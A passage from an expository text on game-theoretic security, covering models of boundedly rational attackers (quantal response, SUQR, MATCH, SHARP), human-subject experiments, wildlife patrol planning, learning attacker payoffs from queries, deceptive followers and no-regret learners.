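The usual starting point is *quantal response*, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often, but not always. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, use its logit form. If $U_a(c,t)$ is the attacker's expected payoff from target $t$ under coverage $c$, the probability of a strike on $t$ is

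$$q_t(c) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(c,t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_a(c,s)}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the attacker's *precision*. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker ignores payoffs and picks a target at random. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best target, and in the limit the attacker best-responds. In between, the attacker is $e^\lambda$ times as likely to strike one target as another worth one point less. The value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on the payoff scale. If every payoff were ten times larger, a precision one-tenth as large would describe the same behaviour.

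In the two-target game, with $p$ again the coverage of A, the attacker expects $6(1-p)$ from A and $3p$ from B. The probability of a strike on A is therefore

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(6-9p)}},$$

and the defender's expected loss is $6(1-p)q + 3p(1-q)$. Take $\lambda = 0.5$. At the equilibrium coverage of 2/3 the two targets tie, the attacker strikes each half the time, and the defender loses 2. The best coverage is slightly higher, at about 0.74. The attacker then strikes A 42% of the time and the expected loss is about 1.94, so knowing the attacker's exact precision saves the defender only 3%.

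The reduction in loss is larger against a less precise attacker. With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker strikes each target half the time whatever the guard does, so the guard should protect the more valuable target, A. The loss is $3 - 1.5p$, which reaches its minimum of 1.5 at $p = 1$. Always guarding A remains the best plan up to about $\lambda = 0.11$.

The guard gives up the minimax guarantee to get these lower losses. If the attacker best-responds, the loss is 2.22 instead of 2 when the guard protects A with probability 0.74, and 3 when the guard never leaves A.

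Mistakes can matter much more when the game is not zero-sum. In the previous section's four-target game, the Stackelberg coverage makes all the targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a quantal-response attacker of any finite precision picks one at random. The defender then gets about −2.08 instead of −0.5.

The best plan against such an attacker is also harder to compute. The linear programs worked because, once the attacker's choice was fixed, the defender's payoff was a weighted sum of the coverages. Under quantal response the coverages also appear in exponents, so the effect of adding coverage to a target varies. Extra coverage deters few attacks while the target is far more attractive than the others, many when it is about as attractive, and few again once the attacker rarely chooses it. The problem is no longer *convex*, so a plan that no small change can improve may still be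 worse than a quite different plan. BRQR, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues use, searches for a local optimum from each of 300 random starting points and keeps the best result. Using more starting points makes BRQR more likely to find the true optimum but doesn't guarantee it.

### Fitting what attracts people

Quantal response still assumes that attackers weigh up expected payoffs, only noisily. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, dropped that assumption too, because people may rely on simpler rules of thumb. In their model, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), the probability of a strike on $t$ is

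$$q_t = \frac{e^{w_1 c_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t}}{\sum_s e^{w_1 c_s + w_2 R_s + w_3 P_s}},$$

where $R_t$ is the attacker's reward if $t$ is unguarded and $P_t$ is the penalty, a negative number, if it is guarded. The weight $w_1$ measures how strongly coverage repels the attacker, $w_2$ how strongly rewards attract it, and $w_3$ how much it prefers milder penalties. There is no separate precision, because doubling all three weights would have the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

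Nguyen and colleagues chose the weights that made the observed attacks most probable. This fitting problem has a single peak, unlike the defender's problem, and is easy to solve. From 33 people playing 10 games they obtained $w_1 = -9.85$, $w_2 = 0.37$ and $w_3 = 0.15$. With these weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage on a target cut its odds of being attacked, relative to any other target, by about 63%. Offsetting that would take about 2.7 more points of reward. The ten points have the same effect at every target in SUQR, whereas in an expected-payoff model their effect would be larger at targets with higher stakes.

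They then compared predictions with choices in 100 other games. A standard statistical test found no clear mismatch in 51% of them for SUQR, against 8% for ordinary quantal response, but it still rejected SUQR in nearly half the games. Adding the defender's own payoffs to the formula did not help.

### Robust rules: COBRA and MATCH

A defender can also prepare for mistakes without predicting them. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents COBRA, an algorithm that assumes the attacker may strike any target whose expected payoff is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. It picks the coverage that gives the defender the best worst-case outcome over those targets. It also allows for *anchoring*, here the tendency of people who have seen little of the patrols to judge the options more equally likely than they are. Its weakness is the sharp cut-off,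 since it offers no protection against a strike on a target just outside the margin.

MATCH replaces the cut-off with a sliding limit. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), require that if the attacker strikes $t$ instead of its best target $t^*$, the defender loses at most $\beta$ times what the attacker loses by the mistake:

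$$U_d(c,t^*) - U_d(c,t) \;\le\; \beta\,\bigl[U_a(c,t^*) - U_a(c,t)\bigr].$$

Among the plans that satisfy this limit, MATCH picks the best one for the defender when the attacker strikes $t^*$. If $\beta$ is very large, the limit has no effect and the result is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If $\beta$ is 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as *maximin*, the plan with the best worst case for the defender.

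With $\beta = 1$, the rule changes the four-target game as follows:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Stackelberg | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Coverage, MATCH | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Defender's payoff if struck, Stackelberg | −0.50 | −1.67 | −1.50 | −4.67 |
| Defender's payoff if struck, MATCH | −0.74 | −1.60 | −1.42 | −3.47 |

The defender gives up 0.24 at target 1, where the attacker is supposed to strike. In return, target 1 is now clearly the attacker's best choice, and a strike on target 4 would leave the attacker 2.73 points worse off. Against a quantal-response attacker with a precision of 0.76, which Yang and colleagues estimated from earlier experiments, the defender would get about −1.27 with MATCH and −2.08 with the Stackelberg coverage.

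### Testing the rules on people

The same research community tested the rules in an online game, because no theorem can establish which mistakes people make. The game was modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the probability that one of three guards was present at each of eight gates, then chose a gate to attack. Most players came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and could earn a bonus for playing well. The researchers excluded anyone who missed an obviously best gate in a test round.

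In the COBRA study, 218 people played 2,960 games with varying amounts of information about the guards. The version of COBRA that combined the margin with anchoring did significantly better than DOBSS, the solver that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. In some cases DOBSS did worse than a simple baseline. Yang and colleagues then found that plans based on quantal response did better than COBRA.

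The later contests produced these results, counting a win only if the difference was statistically significant:

| First rule against second | Players | First wins | No clear difference | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH against quantal response | Online workers | 44 | 54 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR against DOBSS | Intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |
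| SUQR against MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 targets | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with SUQR refitted | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first row comes from Pita and colleagues, who had 363 people play 8,823 games. Quantal response seems to have lost because it predicted badly, since its predictions failed the statistical test in 83 of 100 games. The researchers picked 15 of the games that MATCH had won, estimated a new precision for each, and had 41 people play them again. MATCH won 8, and the other 7 showed no clear difference. Because of how the games were picked, this result is weak evidence about a typical game. The estimated precisions ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a precision measured in one game may be badly wrong in another.

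The other rows come from Nguyen and colleagues, whose experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. They chose 22 sets of payoffs for which the rules gave different coverage, so the table probably overstates how often the choice of rule matters. In the first contest with MATCH, SUQR had the higher average in 16 games, but its lead was under 0.4 points in 8 of them, with payoffs running from −10 to 10.

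When Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the SUQR formula and a tuned $\beta$, SUQR's lead shrank to 5 wins against 3, with 14 games undecided. Much of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from a better description of what attracts people, which a robust rule can also use.

### When attackers come back

Poachers and illegal fishermen return many times, and their earlier results may affect what they do next. Kar, Fang and colleagues (*A Game of Thrones*, 2015) studied this with a game in which players set snares in a park of 25 cells while nine rangers each guarded one cell. Each test had five rounds spread over about two weeks, and an average of 38 people completed all five. The rangers began with a maximin strategy because there were no data yet on how the players behaved. After each round, the researchers refitted the model under test and posted new patrol probabilities.

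Ordinary SUQR's fitted weight on coverage came out positive, wrongly implying that rangers attracted poachers. A defender who believed this would stop randomising and leave some cells permanently open. Kar and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that people take probabilities at face value. When they let perceived probabilities differ from actual ones, the fitted curve showed that players treated low and medium coverage as lower than it was and high coverage as higher. This contradicts prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, in which people exaggerate small probabilities. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* studied a different game and also found probability weighting that contradicts prospect theory.

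Players also reacted to their own results. Of those who succeeded in one round, 75% attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Fixed habits may explain some of that gap, because a player who always prefers lightly guarded cells will succeed more often and keep choosing similar cells.

SHARP, the model that Kar and colleagues built on these findings, scores each kind of cell by its successful attacks minus its failed ones, divided by the total number of attacks, and averages the scores over rounds. A cell's kind depends on its coverage, animals, penalty and distance from the poacher's starting point. A high score gives the animals more weight and the guards and distance less. In one of their examples, success for every attacker raises a cell's subjective utility from about −0.3 to more than 0.8, which roughly triples its odds of being attacked relative to an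 unchanged cell. For kinds of cell that players have not seen, SHARP uses the scores of the five most similar kinds. It also gives all scores less influence in early rounds, when there is little data.

That caution mattered in the second round. In one park layout, SUQR with probability weighting gave the rangers a payoff of −5.26, while maximin gave −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. Every fitted model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin in that round. In another layout, SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its early losses. Kar and colleagues argue that more players would not have solved this, because the first round tested only a few levels of coverage and so revealed little about how people would respond to other levels.

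### PAWS and the limits of poaching data

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, uses models of this kind to plan ranger patrols. Its original version used Bayesian SUQR, which fits separate weights to each attack to account for different types of poacher. In the park game, a version of Bayesian SUQR with distorted probabilities performed worst of all the models. This result is a reason for caution about the model, but online players playing for small bonuses are a poor substitute for poachers.

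Sinha and colleagues report that PAWS has been extensively evaluated in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, and has become part of operations there. They give no figures for snares found or animals saved, so their account is better evidence that PAWS was adopted than that it reduced poaching.

Good data are hard to get in this setting because a round of real patrols lasts weeks or months. Animals lost while a model is still learning may be irreplaceable, and rangers may lose faith in the software if it performs badly at first. Conditions also change. Kar and colleagues mention Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, where an oil refinery was being built as rhinos returned, and where a model might have to start learning again. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues object in *Beware the Soothsayer* that earlier behaviour models need unrealistically large training sets.

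Poaching records are also less complete than data from online games. Researchers see every choice an online player makes, but rangers find snares only where they look. An area with no recorded snares may be safe, or poachers may be working there undetected. If a model treats every such area as safe, patrols based on it could keep returning to the places rangers already know.

### Moving a model to a new population

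The main objection to all of these models is that weights fitted to one group may fail on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more precise than the online workers, at 0.91 against 0.77. With the online workers' weights, SUQR still did well against the experts, but its lead over MATCH was smaller. The lead also narrowed when the game grew to 24 targets, but widened again after refitting on 388 choices.

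So the weights carried over partly between groups that had much in common. All the participants saw exact payoffs and probabilities on a screen, and none had a cause or a livelihood at stake. A terrorist, or a computer program trained on other tasks, could differ from online workers far more than the experts did.

Robust optimisation relies less on predictions. MATCH needs no data on past attacks, and it beat quantal response without any tuning of $\beta$. But it does need the attacker's payoffs, and it allows large losses for the defender when a mistake also greatly reduces the attacker's payoff. This is reasonable if such mistakes are rare. But an attacker in the four-target game might go for the biggest prize every time out of habit. MATCH would then get the defender −3.47 in every round, while a permanent guard at target 4 would get −2.

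A robust model can also cover too narrow a range of attackers. Robust SUQR, which researchers have applied to protecting fisheries, plans for the worst of the attacker types already seen. In the park game, it too fell behind maximin in the second round, because planning for observed types helps little against behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

The defender can compute maximin from their own payoffs alone, so it makes sense to start there and move towards a fitted model as evidence about the attackers builds up. How much the defender loses by waiting depends on the attacker. In the two-target game, where maximin means coverage of 2/3, the loss is about 0.06 a day against an attacker with a precision of 0.5, and 0.5 a day against one who strikes at random.

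## Learning the attacker's payoffs from its attacks

A defender who faces the same attacker many times can work out the attacker's payoffs by experiment. The defender commits to a coverage, sees which target the attacker strikes, and uses what it saw to choose the next coverage. Each trial is called a *query*, and theorists ask how many queries the defender needs before it can compute its best commitment.

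In the two-target game, a defender that doesn't know what the targets are worth to the attacker can still find its best coverage by watching where the attacker strikes. The attacker strikes A if A is unguarded and B if the guard never leaves A, so it switches at some coverage of A in between. It still strikes A at a coverage of 0.5 but strikes B at 0.75, so the switch lies between those two values. Each test at a midpoint halves the remaining interval, and ten tests locate the switch to within 0.001. It lies at 2/3, which is the defender's best coverage. The defender still doesn't know that the targets are worth 6 and 3 to the attacker, only that A is worth twice as much as B, but the ratio is enough in this game.

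### Mapping the regions

With more targets, each one has a *best-response region*, the set of coverages at which the attacker prefers to attack it. The attacker's expected payoff from each target is linear in the coverages, so the boundaries between regions, where two targets give equal payoffs, are flat. The linear programs described earlier use the attacker's payoffs only to describe these regions, so a defender who has found all the boundaries can solve the programs without knowing the payoffs.

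An algorithm for finding the boundaries came in 2009 from Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. It applies to any game with a leader and a follower, and works like this:

1. Query random strategies until every follower action with a reasonably large region has come up at least once.
2. For each action, keep an overestimate of its region. At the start this is the whole space of leader strategies.
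3. Find a point where two overestimates overlap, and query it. The follower picks only one action there, so the point lies outside the region of at least one of the two.
4. Search the line from that point to a known point inside the region, halving it each time, until the response changes. The change marks a boundary that was missing from the map.
5. Query a few points close around it, on both sides, to find the direction of the boundary. Then trim the overestimates and go back to step 3 until none overlap.

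Searching along the line between two known points, one in each region, may fail because a third region can lie across the line, and the search then finds only boundaries that are already known.

If the leader has $d$ pure strategies and the follower has $k$ actions, the number of queries is at most of the order of

$$F k \log k + d k^2 L,$$

where $L$ is the number of binary digits needed to write the solution exactly and $1/F$ is the share of the space that the smallest relevant region takes up. The first term pays for the random sampling and the second for locating up to about $k^2/2$ boundaries.

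The weak point is $F$. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, point out that a region can be so small that random sampling is no better than brute force, even when the leader has only two actions. They replace the sampling with a search of the corners of the overestimates, but they also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential number of queries in general games. In their construction, one follower action is very good for the leader but is a best response only in a tiny region beside one of many corners. Responses elsewhere don't reveal which corner it is, and with 40 leader actions there are about 138 billion corners to check.

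Security games avoid this because the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on that target's own coverage. To check whether the attacker would ever strike a target it has never struck before, the defender can remove the guards from all such targets at once, while covering a known target as heavily as its overestimated region allows. If the attacker still strikes the known target, that target's region is fully mapped. Otherwise, the defender has discovered a new target. Peng and colleagues need only $O(n^3 L)$ queries for $n$ targets if every subset of a schedule is also a schedule (SSAS). *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gave the first polynomial bound for security games, which Peng and colleagues put at about $n^{6.5}L$, ignoring logarithmic terms. For ten targets, $n^{6.5}$ is about 3.2 million and $n^3$ is 1,000.

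Even the better figure is discouraging in practice, because a query counts only if the attacker has had time to see the new coverage. At one query a week, 1,000 queries would take 19 years. Choosing each query can also be computationally hard when scheduling constraints apply.

The attacker may also change from one day to the next. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) lets an adversary choose the sequence of attackers, and proves that the defender can still keep its regret low compared with the best single coverage in hindsight. The reason is easiest to see when every attacker belongs to a known list of types. Drawing the boundaries for all the types on one map divides it into pieces within which every type's choice is fixed. In each piece, the defender's total payoff is a weighted sum of the coverages, so the best coverage lies at a corner or just beside one,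 which leaves a finite number $N$ of candidates. If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, standard no-regret methods keep total regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T \log N}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1. With a million candidates and 10,000 rounds, average regret is under 0.03 per round.

### What an attacker's mistakes reveal

Binary search works only if the attacker always chooses its best response. If the attacker makes one mistake, the defender permanently discards the half of the interval that contains the true value. But the pattern of mistakes is also informative about the payoffs, and Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) show in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that it can make learning much easier.

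Under quantal response, the logarithm of the ratio between two targets' attack probabilities equals the precision $\lambda$ times the difference in their expected payoffs. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game has a precision of 0.5. When the guard covers A half the time, the attacker strikes A on about 68% of days, so the payoff difference is $\ln(0.68/0.32)/0.5 \approx 1.5$ in favour of A. A perfect attacker would strike A every day, which would show only that the difference is positive. When the guard always covers A, the noisy attacker strikes it on about 18% of days, so the difference is about −3. The difference is linear in the probability $p$ that the guard covers A, so these two points determine the line $6 - 9p$, and the attacker's preferred target switches at $p = 2/3$. If the defender doesn't know $\lambda$, it can recover the payoffs only up to scale, but it can still locate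 the switch.

The same argument works in general games. If the leader sees the follower's exact probabilities, $m$ queries are enough for a leader with $m$ actions, however many actions the follower has. (For security games, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues had shown in 2016 that three sufficiently different defender strategies are enough.) In practice, the leader sees single actions and has to estimate the probabilities from repeated play. Wu and colleagues show that the number of observations needed is then of the order of

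$$\frac{m \log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of follower actions, $\epsilon/\lambda$ the permitted average error in the payoffs, $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure and $\rho$ the probability of the follower's rarest action. The advantage disappears as the follower becomes more exact, because $\rho$ approaches zero and the rare actions that carry the information hardly ever occur. Wu and colleagues tested the method only on artificial games, with up to ten million queries, though they report signs that it also works when followers depart from strict quantal response. With real attackers, the unknown form of the mistakes may still be a bigger problem than their number.

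When the attacker makes mistakes, the defender's best choice can also depend on payoffs that would be irrelevant against a perfect attacker. In one of the paper's examples, the follower always gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, so a perfect follower never takes the first. The leader would then choose a row that gives it 1.1 over one that gives it 0.9. But if the follower takes the inferior action, those two rows give the leader −99 and 100. The leader should therefore switch to the second row once the follower errs more than about once in a thousand rounds. At a precision of 8, in the middle of the range Wu and colleagues quote for people, the follower errs 31% of the time.

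### How much past data is enough

Wildlife parks can rarely choose their patrols as experiments. They have old patrol records and the attacks that rangers happened to find. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, analyse this case with the *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, framework. It asks how many observations a learner needs so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average prediction error is within $\alpha$ of the best that its type of model can achieve. Up to constant factors, the answers for $n$ targets are:

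| Type of model | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| SUQR with the same few weights for all targets | $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\frac{n}{\alpha}\right)$ |
| SUQR with a separate constant for each target | $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + n\log\frac{n}{\alpha}\right)$ |
| Any response that varies smoothly with coverage | $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{n^{n+1}}{\alpha^n}\right)$ |

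The flexible model did best at predicting the number of attacks in each of 2,423 one-kilometre squares of Queen Elizabeth National Park, from a data set with only 655 attacks, even though the $n^{n+1}$ in its bound is already 134 million with eight targets. Its error stayed below about 2.15 in 99 of 100 random splits of the data, compared with 2.90 for ordinary SUQR. On a smaller set of choices by online workers, SUQR did better. The bounds cover the worst case, and they describe the distance to the best model of a given type, so a simple model can come close to that best model with little data and still be wrong about poachers.

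A model that predicts attacks well may also be of little use to the defender. If every recorded attack took place under the same patrol plan, a model can predict attacks under that plan very well but provide no information about attacks under any other, including the plan it then recommends. The guarantee that Sinha and colleagues give for the defender's payoff therefore requires data from plans near the true best one and near the recommended one. This may explain why Ford and colleagues found that accurate models sometimes led to poor defences. It also suggests that a park would learn more from varying its patrols than from recording more attacks against the usual ones.

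### Training for the decision

A small error in estimating the attacker's payoffs can also hurt the defender more than a large one. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and three targets equally important to the defender. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best coverage is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A defender who estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is badly wrong about the third target but still chooses the best coverage. Estimates of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 are much closer to the truth, but they lead the defender to choose coverage of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Attacks then succeed 53% of the time instead of 50%.

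In the example, the supposedly best coverage leaves the attacker indifferent among all three targets, so it could strike the third, where it would always succeed. The coverage from the more accurate estimates removes that risk but does three percentage points worse.

The usual method trains a model to predict attacks and then optimises the coverage against those predictions. Perrault and colleagues instead train the model to increase the defender's payoff. At each step, their program computes the best coverage against the current predictions, estimates the payoff from that coverage, and adjusts the predictions to raise it. The records show only how attackers responded to past coverage, so the program estimates responses to new coverage with the SUQR formula, which separates the effect of coverage from the attractiveness of each target.

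On the human choices that Nguyen and colleagues had collected, this *game-focused* training predicted attacks 2% to 20% worse by the standard measure but usually gave the defender a higher payoff. Its largest payoff advantage across the numbers of observed attacks tested was 28% with eight targets, which was only borderline significant, and 66% with 24. In simulations, the advantage disappeared as data became plentiful. The game-focused model made smaller errors on the targets that contributed most to the defender's payoff and larger ones elsewhere.

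However, no one played against the new coverages. Perrault and colleagues scored them with attack probabilities from an SUQR formula fitted to the same experiments, so the comparison assumes that people would have followed that formula. A model of this kind is also harder to reuse, because errors left uncorrected in training may begin to matter if the defender gains a guard or starts to care about a different target.

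### An attacker who misleads the defender

All these methods treat each attack as evidence of what the attacker wants. Letchford and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that either a new attacker arrives each round or the attacker cares only about the current round. An attacker who expects to return can do better by attacking as if it had different payoffs.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out how much a follower can gain by faking its payoffs while the leader learns them. Some earlier studies, including one by Jiarui Gan and colleagues in 2019, limited the follower to a finite list of false payoff tables, which it could try one by one. Others allowed any false payoffs, but only in security games. Birmpas and colleagues allow any false payoffs in any leader-follower game. They prove that the follower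 can make the leader settle on an outcome exactly when that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. To find the best such outcome, the follower solves one linear program for each of its own actions, maximising its true payoff subject to that limit. It can then construct, in polynomial time, false payoffs that lead to this outcome.

The four-target game from earlier shows what this can cost. The defender's maximin payoff there is −2. Against an honest attacker, it learns the Stackelberg coverage and gets close to −0.5, while the attacker gets about 0. Now suppose the attacker behaves as if its payoffs were the false ones below:

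| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff, if covered | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| True payoff, if uncovered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| False payoff, if covered | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.99 |
| False payoff, if uncovered | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

This looks like an attacker that wants target 4 so much that it will switch to target 2 only if target 4 is always guarded and target 2 is almost unguarded. The defender's best commitment against the false payoffs is to cover target 4 all the time and target 2 with probability 0.01. The attacker then strikes target 2 for a true payoff of 1.94, and the defender gets −1.99. No consistent lie could bring the attacker more than 2. The defender ends up with almost exactly what maximin would have given it without any learning.

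The defender can do even worse, because the false payoffs leave the second guard with almost nothing to do, so target 3 may be unguarded. If the defender has stopped learning, the attacker can abandon the pretence and attack target 3, which gives the attacker a payoff of 4 and the defender −3.

To plan such a lie, the attacker must know both players' payoffs and know that the defender will optimise against whatever it infers. The Stackelberg model does not otherwise assume that the attacker knows the defender's payoffs. An attacker that knows them only roughly might still gain from a rough lie, but the theorem does not cover that case.

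A defender can respond by committing in advance to how it will use what it infers. In the example, it could announce that if it ever infers the false payoffs, it will guard targets 2 and 4 permanently. An attacker who really had those payoffs would strike target 4, and the defender would get −2 instead of −1.99, a loss of only 0.01. An attacker who was pretending would have to keep striking a guarded target, getting −5 each time, or reveal the pretense, so this lie would no longer benefit it. Other lies need their own responses, which is manageable if the list of plausible payoffs is short and much harder if the attacker could want anything.

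### Slowing down the learning

Lying usually costs the attacker something now and pays off later, so it matters how much the attacker cares about the future. Suppose a payoff one round later is worth only $\gamma$ times as much to it, with $\gamma$ below 1. Suppose also that the defender waits $D$ rounds before acting on anything it sees. If the attacker's payoffs span a range of $R$, then a misleading strike today can gain it at most

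$$R\,(\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots) = \frac{R\,\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the four-target game, $R$ is 15. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 70 rounds, a lie can gain the attacker at most about 0.09. So the attacker will never choose a target whose payoff is 0.1 less than that of its best one, whatever it knows about the defender's learning method.

The defender still needs a search that tolerates small errors. In the two-target game, an attacker who stays within 0.1 of its best response can mislead the defender only when the coverage of A is within about 0.011 of the switch, so the halving search still ends close to 2/3. In larger games, errors of that size can hide a narrow region entirely. A shorter delay speeds up the search but lets the attacker deviate further from its best response, so the defender has to balance the two.

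The delay must be longer against a patient attacker. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same guarantee takes 957 rounds for each batch of observations, and the wait grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An attacking organisation that plans years ahead and strikes rarely has a $\gamma$ close to 1. The defender can fall back on maximin against such an attacker, or commit in advance to a rule for using its inferences.

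## Steering an opponent that learns

Attackers can learn as well as defenders. An attacker who cannot see the defender's coverage may follow a fixed rule for choosing targets based on its own past results. A defender who knows something about that rule can choose today's patrols partly for their effect on next month's attacks. How much the defender gains depends on the rule.

### Multiplicative weights

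One of the most widely used no-regret algorithms is *multiplicative weights*. It works like this:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out the payoff $u$ that each action would have brought, and multiply that action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$. The *step size* $\eta$ is a small positive number.
4. Go back to step 2.

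Suppose the attacker in the two-target game uses a step size of 0.1 and the guard never leaves A. Each day, a strike on B would yield 3 and a strike on A would yield nothing, so the weight of B grows by 35% a day while the weight of A stays at 1. The probability that the attacker strikes B rises from 50% on the first day to 95% after ten days. These probabilities follow the quantal response formula, with total past payoffs replacing expected payoffs, so the attacker chooses the target with the higher total more reliably as results accumulate.

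If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a short argument shows why regret stays low. With $N$ actions the weights add up to $N$ at the start, and in each round their sum grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta m + \eta^2/8}$, where $m$ is the learner's expected payoff in that round. After $T$ rounds the sum is at least the weight of the best single action, $e^{\eta B}$, where $B$ is what that action would have earned in total. If $M$ is the learner's own expected total, then $e^{\eta B} \le N e^{\eta M + \eta^2 T/8}$, and so

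$$B - M \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best step size makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 59, or 0.006 per round, whatever the opponent does.

### What a planner can secure

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a planner who knows the payoffs can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round in the long run against any no-regret learner. The planner need not know the learner's algorithm. It repeats a mixed strategy close to its best commitment, shifted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the best one. Any other response then gives the learner a payoff that is lower on average by a fixed amount. A learner who kept choosing other responses in a tenth of all rounds, for example, would build up regret in proportion to the number of rounds,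 which a no-regret learner by definition does not do.

The proof assumes that the learner has no *weakly dominated* actions. An action is weakly dominated if some other action or mix of actions always does at least as well. This assumption excludes the patrol game in which no shift could make target 2 the attacker's only best response, because tossing a coin between targets 1 and 3 gives the attacker the same average payoff as striking target 2, whatever the patrol does.

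In the two-by-two commitment game, the Stackelberg value is 2.5. Suppose the follower uses multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds and the leader plays a with probability 0.42 throughout. Action d then gives the follower 0.16 more than c on average. With regret of at most 0.006 per round, the follower can play c in no more than about 4% of rounds, so the leader averages at least 2.35.

Suppose the leader also runs multiplicative weights. Action a gives the leader 1 more than b whatever the follower does, so with a step size of 0.1 the leader plays b less than 1% of the time after 50 rounds. The follower learns to answer with c, and the leader's payoff ends up near 1 per round. Any other no-regret algorithm would have the same result, because each round of b adds 1 to the leader's regret for not having always played a. The committed leader earns more than twice as much, despite a regret of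 nearly 0.6 per round. This is possible because regret is calculated with the follower's moves held fixed, while the committed leader gains by changing them.

The guarantee can fail when several opponents learn at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two no-regret learners in which the planner gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The planner can still secure the payoff it would get by committing to a strategy if the learners responded with a correlated equilibrium among themselves. A defender facing two learning attackers would be in this position.

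### Swap regret and the limit on the planner

In a zero-sum game, the planner cannot get more than its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, because the learner earns at least about as much as its best fixed reply to the planner's average play would earn. The defender in the two-target game therefore cannot push its average loss below 2 in the long run by manipulating a no-regret attacker.

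In other games the answer depends on a stricter kind of regret. *Swap regret* is how much more a player would have earned by replacing each of its actions with another, according to one consistent rule:

$$R^{\text{swap}}_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u(\pi(x_t), y_t) - u(x_t, y_t)\bigr].$$

The rule $\pi$ might replace Right with Mid every time the player chose Right, and leave the other actions unchanged. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with a single fixed action. In 2005 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one whose average swap regret also goes to zero.

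Deng and colleagues prove that a planner cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, that action must be close to a best response to the planner's average play in those rounds, or the learner would gain by swapping it for another action. The planner's average payoff in those rounds is then about what it would get from committing to that average play, and no commitment yields more than the Stackelberg value. The same bound holds for the rounds of every other action, and therefore for the average over all rounds.

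A learner with only two actions has this protection automatically. Besides always playing one action or always playing the other, the only replacement rule is to exchange the two, and its gain is the sum of the gains from those two rules. If neither gain is large, the exchange cannot gain much. So the leader in the commitment game cannot get more than 2.5 against a no-regret follower.

### A game where the planner gets more

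With three actions, many popular algorithms are vulnerable. Multiplicative weights is *mean-based*: it almost always plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, unless the totals are close. Deng and colleagues exploit this in the following game, where the planner picks the row. (The 0.1 stands in for a bonus that shrinks towards zero in their proof.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
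| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid and the planner gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 from either Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

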